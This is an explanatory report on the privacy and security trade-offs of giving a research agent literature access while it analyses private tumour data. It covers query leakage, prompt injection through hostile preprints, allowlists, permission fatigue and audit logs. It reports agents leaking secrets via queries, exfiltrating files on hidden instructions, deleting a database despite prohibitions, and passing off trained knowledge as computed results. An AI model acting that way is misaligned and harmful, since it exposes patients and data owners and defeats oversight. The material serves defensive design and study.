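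Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, measured how much a series of queries reveals. They built 1,001 research questions from synthetic company documents and a fixed collection of web pages, and most questions required an agent to alternate between the two. For example, an agent might have to find a company's growth rate in a private file, then use that figure to search the web. They gave another language model only the web queries, in order, and asked it to infer what the agent was researching and what the private documents contained.

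In one example, the agent searched twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a shop, Lee's Market. In its next query, it asked about something else that had been 15%. Someone who saw all three queries could conclude that the shop's traffic had grown by 15%, although no single query contained both the shop's name and the figure. Gurung and colleagues call this accumulation of information across queries the mosaic effect.

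With the small model Qwen3-4B, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. Telling models to protect privacy helped only some of them, and training a model only to answer more accurately made it leak more. When Gurung and colleagues added a training penalty for revealing queries, leakage fell to 6.5%, while accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. The questions were designed to induce leaks, so agents may leak less in ordinary work. But the tumour group's case is similar to the test, because its list of 214 genes is private and the obvious next step is to search for the top genes by name.

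*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) shows that an agent can reveal private information through the pages it opens, not just through its queries. If the agent gets 20 results about kinase inhibitors and opens only the two about kinase K, the site's operator can infer the agent's interest in kinase K from the clicks alone.

Some tools send the research material itself. Several Claude Science skills that predict a protein's structure can use a public server to find related sequences, and two do so unless the user supplies the necessary files. According to Anthropic, the job then sends the user's protein sequences directly to that server. If the tumour group had designed a new protein as a drug, sending its sequence would disclose far more than a search query would.

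### How a hostile document can lead to data theft

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted text that can influence it, and can send information out. For example, an agent that has a patient file and can run code with network access could open a preprint containing a hidden instruction to copy the file to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, the data may be sent out before anyone reads the write-up.

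The attack fails if any of the three is missing. An agent with no private data has nothing worth sending. An agent that reads only trusted files is unlikely to encounter the attacker's instruction, although a local folder can also contain untrusted text, such as a spreadsheet downloaded with a paper. An agent with no outgoing channel may still follow the instruction and get its analysis wrong, but it can't send data to the attacker.

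Literature access supplies the last two ingredients together, because each search sends out a query and brings back text written by strangers. It therefore raises the risk of theft more than one might expect.

A short allowlist reduces the risk because stolen data has to go somewhere the attacker can collect it. If the agent's code can reach only NCBI and a package source, a request to the attacker's own server fails. But a listed site may accept material from the public, as GitHub does, and an attacker could collect the data there. The application's literature searches don't go through the allowlist. A user in the middle of a long analysis may approve a new address without much thought. The agent could also put private details into a link in its write-up, and a reader who clicked the link would send them out.

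Each extra address the agent can reach needs a reason, and the main question is who can read what the agent sends there. A database that only answers queries is much safer than a site where anyone can open an account and receive files, even if both are respected scientific services.

### Rules for particular data

For some data, the group must follow outside rules rather than weigh these risks for itself. US researchers who use human genetic data often get them from controlled-access repositories, which require an approved application. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) states that entering such data into public generative AI tools, through a prompt or any other interface, violates the terms of access. The rule covers associated data as well as the genetic sequences.

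If the tumour group adds controlled-access tumour data to its folder, switching off PubMed would not bring it into line with the rule, because a remotely hosted model would still receive extracts of the files. The notice gives third-party tools as an example of public tools but doesn't discuss tools that an institution has under contract. The National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data* allows researchers to pass the data only to people and organisations named in their access request. If the AI company isn't named there, the group needs written approval from NIH first.

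The notice also restricts models that researchers train on the data. NIH treats a trained model as derived from the data because it might reveal some of that data. Approved users may keep developing such models if NIH has approved the use, but they may share them only with collaborators who also have approval, and they must give them up when the project closes.

These limits apply until NIH issues further guidance. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (May 2025), NIH asked researchers how to prevent leaks without holding back useful work. A wider proposal from NIH (2025) would set common rules for deciding which human data need controlled access and would simplify its policy on sharing genomic data. Comments on the proposal were due by 18 March 2026.

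Health-privacy law applies to identifiable patient records wherever they come from. In the United States, the main law, HIPAA, binds hospitals, insurers and companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital generally needs a suitable contract with an AI company before sending it identifiable records. HIPAA no longer protects records once someone has properly removed identifying details, including names, exact dates and most locations smaller than a state. European Union law gives health and genetic data extra protection and limits their transfer to other countries.

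Sending a search query can break these rules as easily as sharing a file can. If the agent searches for a rare mutation together with a patient's age, hospital and date of surgery, it may have disclosed information about an identifiable person. In Claude Science, the ready-made connectors to public databases are off by default for organisations with HIPAA compliance enabled, and an administrator has to turn them on. This lets the organisation decide whether to use them, but it doesn't check what a query contains.

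Trusted research environments have the strictest rules. An agent inside one needs a local model and can read only the literature that somebody has brought in. Staff usually check results before a researcher may take them out.

A local model may also be less capable. Fa and colleagues cite patient data and unpublished intellectual property as reasons to run agents entirely inside an institution. In their tests, the best downloadable model completed 82.5% of the required steps, while the best commercial one completed all of them. Those models date from around the start of 2026, so the gap may have changed.

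### Designs that reduce exposure

The tumour group can choose from several designs between full literature access and none. Each removes part of the exposure but makes the literature less useful in some way.

| Design | What it protects against | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy of the literature | Disclosure through queries, theft through the search channel | New papers and retractions, some full texts |
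| Read-only connector | Uploads or changes through the connector | Sources outside the chosen database |
| Separate searching agent | Hostile text reaching an agent that has both private data and a way out | Well-aimed queries |
| Less specific queries | Part of the disclosure | Precision, and sometimes recall |

The group can search a local copy of the PubMed index on its own machine. NLM offers the whole index for download, and downloading all of it doesn't reveal the group's interest in kinase K. The group can also fetch updates without disclosing its interests, as long as it takes all of them.

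*Actions Speak Louder than Words* applies the same idea to web pages. Its system downloads everything that a page links to, whatever the user asked, and the agent then chooses which stored copies to read. This increased the model's running time by about 30% in two tests.

At the current rate, a downloaded copy of PubMed that is six months old lacks about 750,000 records, along with any retraction notices from that period. It also contains the same fabricated and retracted papers as the original, and perhaps the same hidden instructions, although these can do less harm if the agent has no way to send anything out. Paywalls still limit access to full texts, and the group has to build and maintain its own search engine because the download doesn't include PubMed's ranking.

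**A read-only connector** lets the agent query a database but not change anything in it. The ready-made connectors in Claude Science work this way. This stops an agent from posting the patient file through the connector, but the database's operator can still read every query the agent sends. The restriction also gives little protection unless the sandbox stops the agent's code from contacting outside addresses directly.

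**A separate searching agent** keeps private data away from untrusted text. One agent analyses the folder without network access, while another searches the literature without access to the folder. A person or a simple program passes a question to the searching agent and brings back the answer. If the searching agent reads a preprint containing malicious instructions, it has no patient files to leak.

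The answer can still carry the hostile text back to the analysis agent, so that agent must stay offline even after receiving the papers. The group can reduce this risk further by accepting only answers in a fixed format, such as PubMed IDs and short quoted sentences, which also makes them easier to check.

The searching agent sees only the question, so it can miss searches that the data would suggest. An agent with access to the counts, for example, might notice that gene A is active only in tumours from one hospital and search for a laboratory artefact. If the group adds detail to the question to improve the search, it loses some of the privacy it gained, and a question that names kinase K discloses the target no matter which agent sends it. *MosaicLeaks* mentions a system called HierSearch that trains separate agents for local and web search under a common planner, but HierSearch's developers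 did not evaluate privacy.

**Less specific queries** address that disclosure directly. *PromptPET* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites a user's request before it leaves, by removing details, making them more general, replacing them with others, or adding noise that it later filters out. For the tumour group, the first three might look like this:

| Change | Query |
|---|---|
| Original | `gene A AND kinase K inhibitors` |
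| Remove a detail | `gene A` |
| Make it more general | `gene A AND kinase inhibitors` |
| Replace it | `gene A AND kinase M inhibitors` |

Removing kinase K from the query returns many irrelevant papers. The more general version is probably the best compromise, but it may miss papers that name only kinase K. Replacing kinase K with kinase M protects the target well but returns papers on the wrong enzyme, so it is a poor choice for a literature search. *PromptPET* reports 3.3 times as much privacy per unit of lost usefulness as earlier methods, by its own measures.

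The group can also hide its particular interest in gene A by having the agent run the same query for all 214 genes. But the observer then gets the whole list, which may be worth more than the single gene. A standard list that anybody could use, such as every known human kinase, would give away much less. The agent would run a few hundred extra searches, then pick out the papers on kinase K locally.

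*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, finds that information-flow control is the only kind of safeguard that covers both leakage through combined facts and leakage across sessions. Information-flow control software labels private data and tracks everything derived from them. A query that the agent wrote after reading the patient file would carry the label, and the system could block it even if its words looked harmless. A strict version might block nearly every useful search, because the group is interested in gene A only as a result of its private counts, and somebody would then have to decide which queries to release.

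## Who sets the limit and who checks that it held

The tumour group can keep its agent from searching by writing "use only the files in this folder" in the prompt, or by configuring the software so that every search fails. The write-up may look the same either way, but the checks differ. The agent could break the instruction in the prompt, so whoever oversees it has to find out after every run whether it did. If the software blocks searches instead, the overseer has to check that the block covers every route, and check again when the settings or the software change.

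### Instructions and boundaries

Agents may be especially likely to break an instruction *not* to do something. In the eye study, for example, the agent used the injection count although the plan had ruled it out. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* suggests that models reproduce visible patterns more reliably than deliberate omissions. Not searching is also an omission. The paper recommends firm wording, because the agent may treat a word such as "may" as giving it a choice. "Do not query any outside source" is therefore better than "rely mainly on the files", although the agent could still fail to follow it.

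*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and all its backups, even though its instructions prohibited destructive operations. In 2026, several AI laboratories also reported that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests. Stating a limit is therefore enough only if the group could tolerate a breach and someone will check for one.

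Whether a group can tolerate a breach depends on why it set the limit. If it wanted an analysis based only on the counts, it can check the log afterwards, discard a run that broke the limit, and start again. If it wanted to keep kinase K secret, checking afterwards is too late, because the first query has already disclosed the name.

### What a log can show

A log records what the agent did, such as the queries it sent and the code it ran. Some breaches are easy to find there, and one kind leaves no trace at all:

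| What the agent did | Where an overseer could see it |
|---|---|
| Searched PubMed through the connector | In the conversation, as a code step |
| Sent a query from its own code | In the session's notebook |
| Ran a package that contacted an outside service | Perhaps only in the network's records |
| Opened a paper left over from an earlier session | In the code that opened the file |
| Presented trained-in knowledge as a finding from the data | Nowhere |

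Suppose the agent writes that gene A marks the responders in these tumours. It may have computed this from the counts, or it may have learned in training that gene A responds to kinase inhibitors and written the sentence after reading only a few rows. It made no outside call in either case, so a reader can't tell which happened from the lack of searches in the log.

The overseer has to look for the calculation in the log instead. If no output there contains the result, the sentence is not a computed claim, however it is worded. If one does, the number came from the data, but the model's training may still have influenced which genes it tested and which cut-off it chose.

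The group can also test what results the model can already state, in a separate session with no files or search tools. The eye study's researchers did much the same, and they also asked for the unpublished average of one column in the dataset, which the model could not give. If a model can state a result without the files, a correct result in the write-up is weaker evidence that the agent worked it out.

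An empty log shows that the limit held only if the log covers every route. On Enterprise plans, Anthropic can give an organisation read-only transcripts of its members' Claude Science sessions through the Compliance API, a service for retrieving records of how members use Claude. This feature is still in beta, and Anthropic keeps the transcripts for six years by default. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, a page of frequently asked questions, the service captures local sessions when their requests reach Anthropic's servers but misses activity that never leaves the device. A transcript should therefore contain a query that the model wrote, but it may not contain a request that a downloaded package sent by itself.

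Anthropic's *Visibility*, a training page for administrators, advises organisations to turn on recording of Claude Science transcripts before members get access, because they can't fill the gaps later. Organisations with HIPAA compliance enabled don't get these transcripts, although they may have the most reason to want them. Their firewalls can still record which addresses a computer contacted, but usually not the text of an encrypted query.

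An overseer can test a boundary without waiting for a breach. The group could ask the agent to look up a harmless subject, such as photosynthesis, by each route: from its code, through a connector, through the application's literature search and through web search. If the agent is fully restricted to the folder, all four attempts should fail. If one succeeds, the group has found the gap without disclosing anything. The group should repeat the test after updates and on each computer that members use.

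### What the user approves

In Claude Science, the user sets many of the limits by answering permission cards. When the agent requests a connector the user added, the user can allow it once, for the conversation, for the project, or globally. The user can revoke most standing approvals in the settings. Featured connectors that the user has already enabled run without a card.

The approval applies to the connector's tool, not to a particular query. Suppose a member of the tumour group adds a literature connector and, when the agent tries to look up "kinase inhibitors", approves the connector's search tool for the project. A month later, the agent can send "kinase K inhibitors AND liver toxicity" under the same approval, and no approval card appears.

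Li and colleagues treat this as a general weakness of approving an agent's tools. For example, a user who lets an agent search files for a price list may also have let it search the whole home directory. Their program, ConLeash, ties each approval to details of the tool call, including where the data come from, where they go and how sensitive they are. It prompts the user again only when a call goes beyond what the user has approved.

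In a test with 984 recorded sequences of calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of the harmless calls through without a prompt for approval and caught 99.4% of the calls that went too far. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls (95.5%). This kind of approval could in principle cover queries about drug classes but not queries that name kinase K.

A permission prompt protects the group only if somebody reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That doesn't prove users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. A better test is how often they approve clearly dangerous requests.

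Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The study also tested auto mode, in which an automatic check reviews each action instead of the user. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and missed 116. The testers had caught only six of those 116, so combining their review with the automatic check would have blocked very few more.

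Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had no files of their own at stake, so a researcher with unpublished data might be more careful. But the artificial setting alone can't easily explain the decline during a session, and other evidence is consistent with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handle files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the user was approving. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

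For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task and the time they had. The researchers recommend that software not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. For example, an agent allowed to search PubMed could send the name of a secret drug target in a query, which is permitted but probably not what the group intended.

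The one direct test of writing rules in advance, which would seem to solve the problem of tired users, had discouraging results. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied people without professional software backgrounds, who are closer to many laboratory scientists than programmers are. They supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond their request. Salerno and colleagues, summarising the results for 113 participants, report that rules people wrote themselves blocked less of this overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Most of the excessive actions went ahead because a person explicitly approved them.

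People seem to look harder at plans than at individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown and 3% of individual requests, though many of the plan rejections may be about quality and not safety. The tumour group could still have its agent list all the queries it intends to send, then review the list once. A reader is more likely to notice that six queries together reveal the drug's target if they appear in one list than on six separate cards.

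Auto mode is less likely to help with that problem. In Claude Science, it can let the agent use a remote connector without showing a card, after checking that the action is safe. A PubMed query about kinase K is harmless by most standards, and only the group knows that the name is secret, so the check could easily allow it.

### What the administrator controls

On Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator can set limits for everyone in the organisation. According to Anthropic, the defaults depend on the plan and on whether the organisation has enabled HIPAA compliance:

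| Control | Team | Enterprise | HIPAA compliance enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation manages the allowlist | Off | Off | Always on |
| Featured connectors | On | On | Off |
| Connectors that members add | On | Off | Always off |
| Auto mode | On | Off | Always off |
| Jobs on other machines over SSH | On | On | Off |

On an ordinary Team or Enterprise plan, members manage their own allowlists until an administrator takes over. After that, addresses that members allowed earlier stop working, and members can only block more addresses. Members can't get around the administrator's list by turning off the sandbox, because the application then pauses new sessions and messages. Only the administrator can remove GitHub, though some software installations will then fail.

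Once an administrator has edited the allowlist, addresses that Anthropic adds in new versions stay off. New Featured connectors, however, start switched on unless the administrator has chosen "Disable all", so a group that switched off each existing connector individually could find a new one working after an update.

These controls do not cover several routes. Anthropic offers no organisation-wide setting for web search, so the administrator has to turn it off in the configuration file on each computer. If members still manage the allowlist, that file is a poor way to restrict it, because the file's network lists are added to the members' own and, in Anthropic's words, "lock nothing".

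Jobs on other machines are easier to overlook. An agent can send a large calculation to the university's computing cluster over SSH, a standard way to run commands on a remote machine. The job then uses the cluster's network, where the allowlist doesn't apply, so an agent that can't reach PubMed from a laptop may be able to reach it from the cluster. The administrator can switch off SSH jobs, but a group with large datasets may need them.

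The data's owner may be a hospital, a repository or another laboratory. It can set terms of access, as NIH does for controlled genetic data, but it usually can't see the settings on a researcher's computer, so it has to trust the institution that signed the agreement. An owner that wanted more assurance could ask for the allowlist, the configuration file and the results of a test like the photosynthesis search. These would be better evidence than a statement that the researchers told the agent to stay in the folder.

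### Limits from the developer

A developer can restrict what an agent will retrieve or combine even if the user, the institution and the data's owner would allow it. In biology, the main reason is dual use, meaning the same knowledge can help someone develop a medicine or a weapon. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes filters of this kind in Claude Fable 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and outputs for protected areas of biology. When a classifier finds a match, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. The filters respond to subject matter, so an agent restricted to local files can trigger them too.

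Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would affect many legitimate users. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. That figure doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes, or whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one.

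The improvement mostly helps with health questions, teaching and clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, and Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". If the tumour group's agent ran on Fable 5, a search about liver toxicity might send part of the work to Opus 5. The group should then record which model wrote which part, since the two may differ in accuracy.

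Anthropic offers less restrictive safeguards on some other models to life scientists who go through a verification programme. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions a biology access programme for the next version of Fable, developed with the US government. Such programmes reduce the harm to legitimate research, but a developer still decides which research purposes qualify.

### What regulators and journals want to know

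Regulators mostly ask researchers to justify and document their use of AI, and let them choose the access level. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI that produces evidence for decisions about drugs. The FDA asks a company to define the question and the model's role in answering it, assess the risk of a wrong answer, and document why the model is credible enough for that role. The draft excludes drug discovery, so it wouldn't cover the tumour group's early search for a mechanism. It could apply if the group later used the agent's analysis as evidence that the drug is safe or effective.

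The European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes a similar approach. Its 2024 reflection paper makes the company responsible for showing that its models and data are fit for purpose. In January 2026, the two agencies jointly published principles for AI in drug development. The principles call for traceable records of where data came from, how they were processed and which analytical decisions people made.

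Under PRISMA 2020, the reporting standard for systematic reviews, authors should give the full search strategy for every database, the date of each search, and details of any automation tools. Cochrane and other organisations that produce such reviews hold the authors responsible for the result and expect them to report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements. When an agent writes its own queries, somebody must save them for the review to meet these requirements.

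Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which asks authors to disclose their use of AI and to describe it in the methods section if it was part of the analysis. Some studies have more specific checklists. The eye study, for example, followed DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical evaluations of AI systems that support decisions.

None of these rules requires a statement about every route to outside information, but the tumour group could add one in a few sentences: "The agent's code had no network access. We turned off web search and all connectors, and blocked the application's literature search at the firewall. The model could still use what it had learned in training." The group should also give the model's name and version, the dates of the analysis, and the results of its tests of the boundary. If the agent had literature access,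 the group would list the databases and provide the saved queries. Readers can evaluate this much better than "the agent used local files only", which could mean either that the agent was told to use only local files or that it was blocked from using anything else.

### A rule for deciding

The choice between folder-only and literature access can be written as a comparison of expected gains and losses. Access is worthwhile if:

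`gain in accuracy × cost of an error > chance of disclosure × loss from disclosure`

Disclosure here means private information reaching someone who can use it against the group's interests, such as a competitor. The chance of disclosure means the additional chance that comes from allowing searches.

Suppose literature access raises the share of correct conclusions by 7 percentage points, and one disclosure would harm the group 50 times as much as one wrong conclusion. The break-even chance of disclosure is then 0.07/50, or 0.14% per conclusion, which is about one in 700. If the chance is higher, the group should restrict the agent to local files.

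These numbers are illustrative, and the factor of 50 is invented. The 7 points come from *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, where Gemini 3.1 was that much more accurate with its own PubMed queries than with no access. The difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 15. At the high end, the break-even chance of disclosure would be 0.3%, while at the low end access would not be justified however small the chance.

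Changing the assumptions changes the answer considerably:

| Gain in accuracy | Loss compared with one error | Break-even chance per conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points, as for Gemini 3.5 | 50 times | 0.06% |
| 7 points | 50 times | 0.14% |
| 7 points | 10 times | 0.7% |
| 30 points, for an obscure gene and a good search | 50 times | 0.6% |

The 30 points come from the earlier illustration in which a search with 60% recall raised accuracy from 40% to 70%.

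A secret can be lost only once, so it may make more sense to do the calculation for a whole project. If the project produces 20 conclusions, literature access prevents 1.4 errors on average, and the break-even chance of losing the secret is 2.8% for the project.

The chance of disclosure is the hardest number to estimate. In the *MosaicLeaks* experiment, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34% of runs. If that rate applied to the tumour group, and each run produced one conclusion, the chance that a hostile observer sees the queries would have to be below about 0.4% to stay under the 0.14% limit. The group might reasonably believe this of a national library, but perhaps not of an unfamiliar search company. The 0.4% threshold may be too strict, because ordinary work probably leaks less than the experiment did.

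The loss may also fall on someone other than the person who benefits from access. A researcher could get a better-supported conclusion while the university loses a patent or patients lose their privacy. This is a good reason to have an administrator or the data's owner estimate the loss, rather than the user waiting for the result. If the terms of access prohibit disclosure, the rule doesn't apply, because the group has no right to risk disclosure for the sake of accuracy.

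The group can also change the comparison by using less specific queries or a local copy of PubMed. If the group can afford to maintain a local copy, even a small gain in accuracy could justify literature access.
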